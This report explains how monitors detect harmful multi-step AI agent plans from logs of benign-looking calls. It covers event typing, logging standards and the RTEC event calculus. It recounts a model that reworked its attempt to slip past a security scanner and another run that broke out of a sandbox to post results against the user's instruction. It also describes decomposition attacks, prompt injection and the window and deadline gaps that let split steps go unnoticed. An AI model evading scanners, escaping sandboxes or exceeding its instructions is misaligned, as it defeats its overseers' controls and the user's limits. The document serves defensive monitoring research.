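# Detecting multi-step agent plans from logs of individually benign actions

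## Why harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can query a database, write a file, run a command or send an email, and it chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. Companies that use agents log these actions, partly to check for misuse. But a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary actions. For example, exporting a file and sending a link are both ordinary, but together they may leak data. Methods for detecting such plans therefore analyze the log as a sequence. These methods come from several fields, some much older than language models, and they differ in the prior knowledge they require and in what the log must contain.

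### What an agent's log holds

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the output to the conversation before the next step.

A tool call has two parts, the tool $d$ and the arguments $u$ that the agent passes to it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write its execution as

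$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s'),$$

where $s$ is the state of the environment before the call, $f$ is the feedback that the agent gets back, and $s'$ is the state afterwards. The change from $s$ to $s'$ matters a good deal for what follows, because a call can leave something behind (a file, a link, a new permission) that a later call picks up. Early research on tool use mostly asked whether a model could choose the right tool and format one valid call. Xu and colleagues describe how the field has since moved to long chains of calls that depend on one another.

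A log of such a chain mainly records what the user wrote, what the agent wrote, the tool calls, and their results. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected all four for every run in *AgentHazard*, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers. The data company Snowflake, describing its own detector in *Beyond the Prompt*, adds timestamps and metadata. Companies seldom keep these entries in one place. David Mytton, who heads the security vendor Arcjet, complains in SC Media's *Why context rules in the AI era* that the prompt may be in one system, the tool call in a second and the policy decision in a third, which leaves investigators with fragments.

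An event is one time-ordered record of something that happened, such as a tool call with its arguments. A trace is the ordered sequence of events that a system records for an agent; many papers call this a "trajectory". A run is one execution of a task by an agent, and it leaves one trace. A monitor is a program or model that reads a trace and decides whether to flag it. Events also include things people do, such as a user sending a message or a manager giving approval, which is why Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* lists human approvals and refusals among the things to log, alongside tool calls.

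### A log and its benign twin

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent exports customer records to a file at 09:00, compresses the file at 09:20, creates a share link to the compressed file at 11:00, and sends the link to an address outside the company at 15:00. Nobody has approved the recipient, who has no legitimate reason to have the records.

Suppose a second log has the same four calls, with the same arguments and the same times to the minute, but in this one an authorised employee approved the recipient, an auditor, at 08:30.

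| Time | Event | Harmful log | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | An authorised employee approves the recipient, an auditor | absent | present |
| 09:00 | The agent exports customer records to a file | present | present |
| 09:20 | The agent compresses the file | present | present |
| 11:00 | The agent creates a share link to the compressed file | present | present |
| 15:00 | The agent sends the link to an outside address | present | present |

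Even the outside address is the same in both logs, and the arguments of the 15:00 call do not identify who reads the mail there. The only recorded difference is the approval. If the company keeps its approvals where the monitor cannot read them, the two traces are identical, so no monitor can tell them apart.

The example is simplified, but researchers worry about similar cases. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which proposes a way to predict violations before they occur, starts with an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, then calls an external e-mail service. A reviewer would probably approve each step, but together the steps leak customer data.

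### What a check on single calls misses

A per-call check can be modeled as a function $g$ that takes one call with its arguments and returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass). Over a run with calls $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, the check intervenes exactly when $g(c_i) = 1$ for some $i$. The outcome is therefore the same if the calls are shuffled, spread over a month, or divided among four employees who don't know each other. But the example is a leak because the file at 09:20 is the file from 09:00, the link leads to that file, and the message comes last. The 15:00 call contains only a link and an address, and it need not include the word "customer".

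A per-call check can prevent the leak, but only by treating both twins alike. For example, a company could set $g$ to block every link that goes to an outside address, but this would also block the auditor's copy and every other legitimate link to a client or supplier. A check that looked up the approval before passing the 15:00 call could separate the twins, but its decision would then depend on an earlier event, making it a small monitor of sequences.

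The same idea has a formal version for requests. Pramod and colleagues consider a user who splits a harmful intent $h$ into sub-requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ such that

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

that is, the requests together accomplish $h$ and no single one does. This leaves a gap, since half of a weapon recipe does not suffice for a weapon and still looks alarming. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) closes it with a further condition: a classifier with no memory, which sees each request alone and with no account history, should allow every one of them.

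Many harmful tasks can be split into steps that look benign on their own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six subtasks each and showed every subtask separately to three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe). Each guard model labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. The splitting procedure was designed to produce this result, so the figure is little evidence of how often a real attacker finds such a split.

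Feng and colleagues did something similar, then rejoined the steps. Their four guard models flagged between 0.87% and 4.11% of tasks from the first step alone, and between 15% and 27% when given all the steps in one text. Joining the steps helped but still left most of the harmful tasks unflagged, though the guard models were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and were given descriptions of the steps rather than a log of executed calls.

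### Who or what put the steps together

The four calls in the example could have come about in different ways. One is a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful request into sub-requests that each look harmless. The user might ask for an export, then a smaller file, then a link, and finally ask the agent to forward the link. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a larger, real case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September of that year. According to Fortune (2025), the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations, and said that the attackers had broken their attacks down into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" for Claude.

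The user may also be innocent. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in data that an agent reads, and the agent follows it. In the example, the agent might open a supplier's document that contains an instruction to package the customer records and mail them out. The user's messages in such a trace contain nothing harmful, and the evidence is in a tool result.

Finally, an agent can exceed its task when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National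 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that a prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition, because the agent followed an adversary's instruction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives first-hand examples from the company's internal use of a model that works for long periods without supervision. In one, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model rearranged its next one so that no single piece would trigger the scanner. Its messages and reasoning openly described the workaround, which helps anyone reading the trace, but another agent might not disclose what it was doing. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that reads the whole trace. The company reasoned that oversight has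 to consider what outcome a sequence is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Another of OpenAI's cases shows that the boundaries between the categories are not always clear. The user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it offline, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Those instructions came from data, as in a prompt injection, but there was no adversary, so under the agencies' definition this looks like an uninstructed action.

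In a decomposition attack, the evidence is spread across the user's messages, whereas a monitor can detect overreach only by comparing the agent's actions with its task. Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should concentrate on the agent's actions, whatever the origin of the harm, since only those actions can cause it. This seems right but incomplete for the invented log, where the four calls are the same in every version of the story. Because the calls are also the same in the benign twin, the monitor still needs the rest of the trace.

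### Pattern, rule or goal

An analyst with the log on the desk can put three different questions to it, and different families of methods answer them.

An analyst can describe a suspicious combination of actions in advance, then use methods for recognising event patterns to search the log for it. The combination might be an export, a compression, a share link and an outside message, in that order, within a day and involving the same data. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University suggests a simpler pattern, in which an agent is denied access and then tries another way in. The four-call pattern matches the harmful log and the benign twin equally well, unless the analyst also makes missing approval part of the pattern.

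A monitor can check whether the log breaks a rule. For example, the company might require an authorised employee to approve a recipient before any customer data goes to that recipient. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and elapsed time, can express this rule exactly, and a program can check a trace against it. The harmful log violates the rule at 15:00, while the twin does not violate it. This check works only if someone has written the rule. Arora complains that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what they may do, so their monitors check against a vague idea of good behaviour.

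Plan recognition infers an agent's goal or plan from some of its actions, which here means finding the goal that best explains the log. At 09:20 the two calls so far fit a backup, a delivery to an auditor and a theft about equally well. The share link makes a plain backup less likely, and the message at 15:00 nearly rules it out. Whether there is an approval then determines which of the other two explanations is more likely.

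The questions are worth keeping separate because their answers can differ. If the employee approved the auditor by telephone and forgot to record it, the log breaks the rule even though no harm has occurred. The log would follow the rule if a corrupt employee had approved an accomplice at 08:30, but the records would still be gone. Two newer families of methods are harder to assign to one question. Models that learn what normal sequences look like reverse the pattern question by measuring how far a trace departs from ordinary work. A language model that reads the whole trace can address any of the three questions, depending on its instructions.

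### Two error rates

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign runs it flags. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful runs and 20 of 1,000 benign ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags every run has a perfect detection rate. Pramod and colleagues cap the false-positive rate at 10% and ask how much harm a monitor can catch within that limit.

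Whether a 10% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on volume. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* reports that the company processes about 18,000 internal traces a day. If nearly all are benign, a 10% false-positive rate would produce about 1,800 false flags a day. Snowflake reports flagging under 0.2% of traces, or fewer than 36 a day.

Benign runs look harmful often enough to make this a real constraint. The security company Sophos found, in *When AI agents look like attackers*, that its detection software cannot distinguish some of what ordinary coding agents do on customers' machines from an intruder's activity. Snowflake provides a large-scale example close to the benign twin. Over three weeks, it ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions of staff employed to attack the company's own systems with permission. The detector picked up risky activity from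 every one of them, but raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of their work into account. These are Snowflake's own figures, and because all the testers had permission, they measure only false positives, not the detection rate.

When Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions, it confirmed 21 as detections and found 561, about 92%, to be authorised work. That percentage is easily confused with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that get flagged. Because harmful runs are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is tiny.

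The detection rate also ignores when a monitor raises its flag. A monitor that flags the invented log at 15:01 counts as detecting the leak, even though the link is already in the recipient's inbox. Pramod and colleagues therefore also compute a stricter score, in which a detection counts only if the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the harm itself.

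## Turning an agent's log into a stream of events

Each tool's developer decides what its calls look like. One mail tool may put the addressee in a field called `to`, another may call the field `recipient`, and a third may take the whole message as a single string. A rule such as "no customer data goes to an outside recipient without approval" doesn't mention these formats. Before a monitor can apply the rule, a program has to translate each call into an event with a type (an export, a deletion, an approval) and extract the data the rule refers to. Translation mistakes carry over to every later step. If the program records a deletion as a lookup, the monitor won't apply any rule about deletions to it.

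### From a raw call to a typed event

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) built a translation of this kind in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* to replay recorded runs through a rule checker without running any agent. Their program first parses a call's arguments from JSON text into named fields. It then assigns the call a type by searching the tool's name for keywords. "Delete" or "purge" marks a destructive action, "disable" or "unlock" the removal of a protection, "transfer" or "pay_" a payment, "send_email" or "share" an export, and "set_" or "execute" a change to a device or configuration. Another list, with words such as "confirm" and "approve", marks approvals. Names that begin with "get_", "read_" or a similar prefix get no type, because a lookup doesn't change anything or grant permission.

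In one recorded run, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The program drops the first two calls because they have no type, which leaves a stream of an approval followed by a destructive action. It also discards the arguments for its general rules. For more specific rules, it keeps the payee or recipient and checks whether the same value appeared earlier in a structured field, such as the sender line of a message.

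We can apply the same keyword lists to the invented log from the previous section once we give its tools plausible names. Here *r* is the outside address and *L* is the share link.

| Time | Call | Type from the keyword list | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 (benign twin only) | `approve_recipient`, for *r* | approval | An employee approves *r* |
| 09:00 | `export_records`, from the customer table to `c.csv` | export | Customer records go into `c.csv` |
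| 09:20 | `compress_file`, from `c.csv` to `c.zip` | none (dropped) | The contents of `c.csv` go into `c.zip` |
| 11:00 | `create_share_link`, for `c.zip` | export | *L* now opens `c.zip` |
| 15:00 | `send_email`, to *r*, with *L* in the body | export | *r* can open `c.zip` |

The 09:00 event has the wrong type. The records only moved to a file inside the company, but the call gets the same type as sending them outside the company because the tool's name contains "export".

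Dropping the compression call loses more information, because it is the only call that connects `c.csv` with `c.zip`. Without it, the stream shows customer records going into one file and a link to a different file going out. Whether a call is irrelevant therefore depends on the rule. If a rule only requires some approval at some earlier point, the calls in between don't affect the result, so Kekatos and colleagues can safely drop untyped calls. But a rule that follows data from one file to the next needs those calls.

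The arguments are not enough either. *L* first appears in the result of the 11:00 call, and at 15:00 it is somewhere in the text of an e-mail. To connect the two events, the program has to read tool results and search message bodies for values from earlier events.

### Shell commands and free text

Classifying calls by tool name works when each tool does one thing. But many agents also have a tool that runs any command in a terminal, and you can learn almost nothing about a particular call from the tool's name. Kekatos and colleagues' keyword list puts every tool with "terminal" or "execute" in its name into the device and configuration class, so listing a folder's contents and erasing the folder produce the same event. If the agent in the invented log had done all its work through a tool called `terminal`, the stream would contain no exports.

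A command's text doesn't always show what the command does. `rm old.log` is plainly a deletion, but `python cleanup.py` could do almost anything, depending on the contents of `cleanup.py`, which the agent may have written an hour earlier. `cp "$SRC" "$DST"` copies a file, but an earlier command set the variables that name the file and its destination. A single line can also chain several commands, so one call may need to be split into several events.

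A tool call can be written as $\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$, where running tool $d$ with arguments $u$ in state $s$ returns a result $f$ and a new state $s'$. A keyword list assigns the call a type from $d$ alone, while a program that reads commands also uses $u$. Neither is enough for `python cleanup.py`, because its type also depends on the script, which is part of $s$. An alternative is to compare $s$ with $s'$ and type the call by its effects, such as a new file or a changed permission, but this requires operating system records in addition to the agent's log.

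*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer record, in which each step of an agent's plan comes with a side-effect category (file, database, network or compute), the permissions it requires, and flags for irreversible and sensitive actions. Its monitor also scans the arguments for passwords, sensitive file paths and sensitive database fields. On synthetic test cases, this scan raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for detecting access to sensitive data from 0.273 to 1.000. The perfect score is weak evidence about performance on real calls, since the test cases came from nine fixed templates, but the low score without the scan suggests that a monitor can do much worse if it ignores arguments. Someone still has to set the flags correctly, which is hard for a command like `python cleanup.py` because the command doesn't show what the script does.

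Free text is also hard to turn into events. When a user writes "yes, go ahead," the program has to find the proposal being approved, because the message doesn't identify it. In other cases the harm is in the text itself, but the typed stream records that the agent sent a message and omits what it said. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the attacks in one of their collections in this group, which includes harmful messages.

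### The collections of recorded runs

To measure how well typing works, researchers need labeled traces. Kekatos and colleagues used three public collections, all built to study agent safety or attacks on agents.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests prompt injection in four settings: banking, Slack, travel and a general workspace. It comes with about 36,700 recorded runs, each labelled for whether the injected task succeeded and whether the user's own task did. Most of the detailed results concern the 6,899 runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of these, 6,680 contained an attack, which succeeded in 1,931. Only 123 were usable benign runs, and the other 96 had no readable tool calls.

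STAC (Li and colleagues, 2025) has 483 attack chains in which every step is benign except the last, which is harmful. A check on single calls could in principle catch that last step, so STAC does not test detection of attacks in which every call would pass inspection on its own. It also cannot be used to compute a false-positive rate, because it has no benign runs.

The third collection, R-Judge (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), has 571 records of agents at work, 301 unsafe and 270 safe. Most of the unsafe ones involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice. These harms are hard to detect from the types of calls the agents make, and a general set of rules about risky actions flagged under a quarter of them.

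### How often keyword typing is wrong

Matching on parts of words can cause errors. Kekatos and colleagues had included the string "ack" to catch tools that acknowledge something, but "ack" is also part of "slack", so it matched 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. Each call counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in the same run. Another keyword, "transaction", misclassified lookups such as `get_scheduled_transactions` as payments. Correcting these errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

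They then compared the corrected keyword lists with labels that people had assigned by hand to 54 tool names, without looking at the detection results. A tool could belong to more than one class. The keywords assigned 27 class labels correctly, assigned 3 wrongly and missed 5, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{27}{27+3} = 0.90, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{27}{27+5} \approx 0.84.$$

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the keywords found. Recall was lowest for exports, the class that matters most for detecting data leaks. The keywords missed 2 of the 6 export tools, but six tools are far too few for a reliable estimate.

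A language model can also assign types, by reading what a tool does instead of matching its name. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, by whether they act on their environment. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81%. The keywords gave exactly the right main class for 87% of names, but the categories differ, so the two figures don't show which method is better. Both are for tools rather than individual calls, so neither covers the terminal problem.

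The effect of typing on detection is easy to isolate in AgentDojo because its runs contain no approvals. Each of Kekatos and colleagues' general rules requires an approval before a risky action of one class, so in AgentDojo a rule fires whenever an action of its class appears. The researchers repeated the replay with four ways of assigning tools to classes.

| Assignment of tools to classes | AgentDojo detection rate | AgentDojo false-positive rate | STAC detection rate |
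|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword lists | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, without any tool that matched several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
| Keywords, plus the classes they had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |

Assigning action types by hand instead of by keyword raised the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the false-positive rate by almost 15. The hand labels added risky actions that the keywords had missed, and ordinary work contains many such actions, such as sending e-mails and paying bills. The benign sample is small (43.9% is 54 runs out of 123), so the exact size of the increase in false positives is uncertain. Even perfect typing would not fix the false positives, because an authorised payment has the same type as an unauthorised one.

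Some calls don't fit any existing class. Kekatos and colleagues count 136 STAC chains that end in an action outside their five classes, such as a change to a spam rule or a calendar entry. To cover these actions, someone would have to define new classes and decide which rules apply to them, since adding keywords to the existing classes would not help.

### Why the recorded runs lack approvals

The rest of the record could help separate authorised from unauthorised work, so Kekatos and colleagues also audited which fields the three collections contain. The percentages below are the shares of runs or records in which each field is available.

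| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after | none | none | none |
| Whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

The counts in the approval row are 0 of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 chains in STAC and 2 of 571 records in R-Judge. The low figures for recipients are weaker evidence of missing information, since some tasks may have no recipient to record. All the collections give the order of the calls but have no real timestamps, so a rule with a time limit, such as "within a day of the approval", cannot run on them.

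The approvals are missing more because of how the benchmarks run than because of how they log. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, so the user needs a turn after the agent proposes it. Each of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start. No parser could recover an approval from such a run, because the user never had a chance to give one.

Users in STAC have 2.61 turns per run on average, and their messages sometimes contain permission-like language. A loose keyword search found such language in 70 chains, and a stricter search found it in 39. It came before the harmful step in only 3 chains (0.6%), and an approval that comes later cannot authorise or prevent that step.

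For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of airline and retail tasks. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and users send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the user explicitly gave permission before a tool call that made a change, always in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a search of tool names would have missed all of these approvals, which appear only in the conversation.

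Of the τ-bench runs, 88.7% contain a change, and about 59% of those have a recorded approval before it. In the rest, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the user may have worded it in a way that the search missed. τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure detection, but it shows that approvals appear in a log when the interaction allows for them. If a company's agents run overnight without a human, its logs will lack these approvals, as AgentDojo's do, whatever format they use.

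### Twelve fields and the questions they answer

Based on the audit, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should carry twelve fields.

| Field | Question that a monitor can answer with it |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | How long after the approval did the action take place? |
| `actor` | Which agent or person acted? |
| `tool` | Which piece of software carried out the action? |
| `action` | Was it a payment, a deletion, an export or something else? |
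| `object` | Is this the same file or record as in an earlier event? |
| `recipient` | Who received the data or the money? |
| `source` | Where did a value, such as an account number, come from? |
| `approval_id` | Which approval, if any, covers this action? |
| `session_id` | Which events belong together, and was this contact known before the session began? |
| `state_before` | Was the file already shared before the call? |
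| `state_after` | What did the call change? |
| `trust_domain` | Did the information come from a system that the company trusts, or from text that an outsider could have written? |

In the invented log, the harmful trace and its benign twin would now differ at 15:00, where `approval_id` would point to the 08:30 approval in one trace and be empty in the other. The monitor would also need to check that the approval was for the same recipient, since an approval for a different recipient would also fill the field.

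The researchers say the fields are easy to record because the software around the agent already has all of them when it makes a call. This is surely right for the time, the tool and the session. It is less convincing for the object and recipient of a terminal command, which that software may not know until the command has run, or for the state, since someone must first decide which part of a company's systems to record before and after each call. The researchers also note that adding a field does not create the event it describes, so an `approval_id` column stays empty in a system where nobody can approve anything.

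### What current logging standards record

Several organisations are writing standards for agent logs that only partly overlap with the twelve fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use for software logs, records operations as "spans", each with a start and end time. For a tool call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. They make the arguments and result optional, and warn that these may contain sensitive information. They also advise against recording prompts and model outputs by default, because of storage costs and privacy rules. As an alternative, this content can be stored externally, with a reference to it in the span.

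With these defaults, the invented log would contain only four tool names and their times. It would omit the recipient, both files and the link unless the company turned on recording of arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds identifiers for the agent, the conversation and any data source the agent uses. Both documents have the status "development", and OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, so the fields may change.

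The security foundation OWASP is developing an Agent Observability Standard that builds on OpenTelemetry and on OCSF, a common format for security events. The example records in OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* are closer to what a monitor needs. They contain the time, the agent, the session, the tool and its arguments in readable form, and a destination. In the example, the destination is the database server that handled the call. For an e-mail it would presumably be the mail server, so a monitor would still have to get the recipient from the arguments. OWASP also defines a point just before each tool call where other software can inspect the call and refuse it.

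One field in the OWASP records holds a reason for the call, such as "User requested customer information". If the agent writes that text, it isn't evidence that a user asked. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer make and record the authorisation decision, including any human approval, instead of relying on the model's own reasoning. The Kubernetes proposal *0033 Observability* partly does this by logging a span for the permission rule that a gateway checks before the agent reaches a tool. The span records whether the agent had access to the tool, but not whether someone approved sending these records to this recipient.

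*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expires in February 2027. It requires every record to include a time, an agent, a session and an action type, but the types are broad ("tool_call", "decision", "delegation"), so an export and a deletion get the same type.

The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, to protect privacy. Each record stores a hash of the tool's parameters, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. Identical parameters produce identical hashes, so a monitor could notice an exact repetition. But one hash covers all the parameters together, and changing a single character changes the whole hash, so the monitor could not tell from the hashes that the e-mail at 15:00 contains the link from 11:00. Companies may keep the raw data in a separate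 system and link it to the record by the record's identifier. The monitor then needs access to both.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OWASP | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and recipient | In the arguments, which are off by default | In the readable arguments | Only as part of a hash |
| Source of the data | Identifier of a data source, where one applies | No field in the examples | No readable field |
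| Approval | No field | No field in the examples | Optional record of a human override, and a link to an authorisation record |
| State before and after | No field | No field in the examples | Only for changes to the agent itself, such as a pause |
| Trust | No field | No field in the examples | A level for how well the agent's identity is verified |

In the last row, the trust level in Sharif's draft describes the agent, whereas `trust_domain` describes the information the agent acted on. An agent with a fully verified identity can still take a payee's account number from a stranger's e-mail. The linked authorisation record documents the decision to let the call proceed, but software can make that decision without any human having approved the recipient.

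## Recognising composite events by pattern

Once a log is a stream of typed events, a program can search it for composite events, which are situations that an analyst defines by a pattern over several simpler events and their order, timing and shared data. Composite event recognition is older than language-model agents. Alevizos, Artikis and colleagues (2018), in *The Complex Event Recognition Group*, list network attacks, payment fraud and cardiac arrhythmias among its uses.

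Two designs matter most for agent logs. One keeps a record of facts that events make true or false, such as "this link opens a file of customer data". The other moves through a pattern step by step as matching events arrive. Both can express the leak in the invented log, but they discard different information, and an attacker would have to evade them in different ways.

### Facts that persist until something ends them

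The Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a way to write logic programs about events and their effects. Its central object is the fluent, a property whose value changes as events start and end it. Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras (2015), in *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus*, describe RTEC, which adapts the calculus to live streams and builds its patterns from five predicates.

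| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `happensAt(E, T)` | Event E occurs at time T |
| `initiatedAt(F = V, T)` | A period in which fluent F has value V starts at time T |
| `terminatedAt(F = V, T)` | A period in which F has value V ends at time T |
| `holdsAt(F = V, T)` | F has value V at time T |
| `holdsFor(F = V, I)` | I is the list of maximal intervals in which F has value V without a break |

Whoever writes a pattern supplies the rules for starting and ending each fluent. RTEC supplies the law of inertia, which makes a fluent keep its value until something ends it:

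$$\text{holdsAt}(F{=}V,\,T) \iff \exists\, T_s < T:\ \text{initiatedAt}(F{=}V,\,T_s)\ \text{and no}\ T_f\ \text{with}\ T_s < T_f < T\ \text{ends}\ F{=}V.$$

Starting a different value also ends the old one, so a fluent never has two values at once.

In an example from *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vehicles* (Tsilionis, Koutroumanis and colleagues, 2019), events start a fluent at times 100 and 110 and end it at 125 and 135. The fluent holds at every time after 100, up to and including 125. The start at 110 has no effect because the fluent already holds, and the end at 135 has no effect because the fluent has already ended. RTEC finds such an interval by matching a starting point with the first ending point after it.

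### The invented log as a set of rules

The leak can be written as five rules. Capital letters are variables, the arrow means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
initiatedAt(in_file(F) = true, T) <-
    happensAt(export(customers, F), T).

initiatedAt(in_archive(G) = true, T) <-
    happensAt(compress(F, G), T),
    holdsAt(in_file(F) = true, T).

initiatedAt(behind_link(L) = true, T) <-
    happensAt(create_link(G, L), T),
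    holdsAt(in_archive(G) = true, T).

initiatedAt(approved(R) = true, T) <-
    happensAt(approve(R), T).

happensAt(leak(R, L), T) <-
    happensAt(send(R, L), T),
    outside(R),
    holdsAt(behind_link(L) = true, T),
    not holdsAt(approved(R) = true, T).
```

Repeated variables join events. In the second rule, `F` must be the same file in both conditions, so compressing a different file does not start the fluent. A full version would also need rules that end these fluents, for instance when someone deletes the link or withdraws the approval.

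| Time | Event | What RTEC derives |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 (benign twin only) | An employee approves *r* | `approved(r)` starts |
| 09:00 | Export to `c.csv` | `in_file(c.csv)` starts |
| 09:20 | Compression to `c.zip` | `in_archive(c.zip)` starts |
| 11:00 | Creation of link *L* | `behind_link(L)` starts |
| 15:00 | Message with *L* to *r* | `leak(r, L)` in the harmful log, nothing in the twin |

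Here `not` means that the program cannot prove the approval, which is weaker than knowing that nobody gave it. If someone gave approval but it wasn't recorded, the program still reports a leak. The recorded runs in AgentDojo contain no approvals, so the condition would always be true there.

The rules above need separate fluents for files, archives and links because Artikis and colleagues restrict RTEC to hierarchical definitions, in which no fluent depends on itself. A single fluent, "this object holds customer data", would be neater, but it would have to depend on itself. If the agent compresses `c.zip` into a second archive, `d.zip`, no rule covers `d.zip`, and a link to it sets off no alarm. To catch this, someone has to anticipate the second compression and write a rule for it.

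RTEC can also take unions, intersections and differences of intervals, which helps with questions about duration. Suppose a manager approves the recipient at 16:30, after the message has gone out. Subtracting the approved period from the period in which the recipient could open the file leaves an hour and a half of unapproved access, from 15:00 to 16:30.

### How much of the past to keep

A live detector cannot keep every event forever. RTEC runs at query times $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, and at each one it considers only the events in

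$$(Q_i - \omega,\ Q_i],$$

where $\omega$ is the length of the window. It discards anything older.

A detector that needs all four calls in its window at once will miss this chain if the window is four hours long, because the 09:00 export drops out at 13:00, two hours before the 15:00 message. An eight-hour window can hold the whole chain, but only for a query run at or after 15:00 and before 17:00.

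The window also has to be long enough to include the approval. For a query at 15:00, a window of six and a quarter hours starts at 08:45. It contains all four calls but not the 08:30 approval, so the detector would report the benign twin as a leak.

Fluents reduce this problem. When a fluent is still true at the start of the window, RTEC keeps its start time, even though the event that started it is gone. With hourly queries, `behind_link(L)` would be retained until 15:00, and the five rules would detect the leak with a four-hour window. The approval in the twin would be retained in the same way.

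The drawback is that some fluents never end. Tsilionis and colleagues found that some of their composite events lasted too long because a vehicle could go 24 hours without sending a position. They propose RTEC's "deadlines", which end a fluent automatically at a set time after its last start. But a deadline has the same weakness as a short window. With a three-hour deadline, `behind_link(L)` would end at 14:00, and an agent that waited another hour would go undetected.

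Events can also arrive late, which is likely if a company keeps approvals in a separate system. Suppose the 08:30 approval reaches RTEC at 15:10, after the 15:00 query has reported a leak. With an eight-hour window, the 16:00 query recomputes everything since 08:00, finds the approval and withdraws the report. A four-hour window would leave the false report in place, because RTEC would discard the approval on arrival.

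An operator can configure RTEC to delay a report until no late event could change it. With hourly queries and an eight-hour window, this would delay the 15:00 report until 22:00.

### Measured speed

Artikis and colleagues tested RTEC on hand-made annotations of 28 staged surveillance videos, looking for events such as a person leaving an object behind. The original data had about 179 events a second. To raise the load, they made ten copies with new identifiers, which gave about 1,800 events a second and windows of up to 192,000 events. RTEC ran a query every five seconds and kept up in every setting, even on a single processor, so its maximum rate may be higher than 1,800 events a second.

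Part of this speed comes from indexing rules by the names of the events and fluents they concern. An event that no pattern mentions therefore takes very little processing, and the stream doesn't need filtering first. RTEC also stores the intervals it has computed and looks them up when evaluating other rules that use them.

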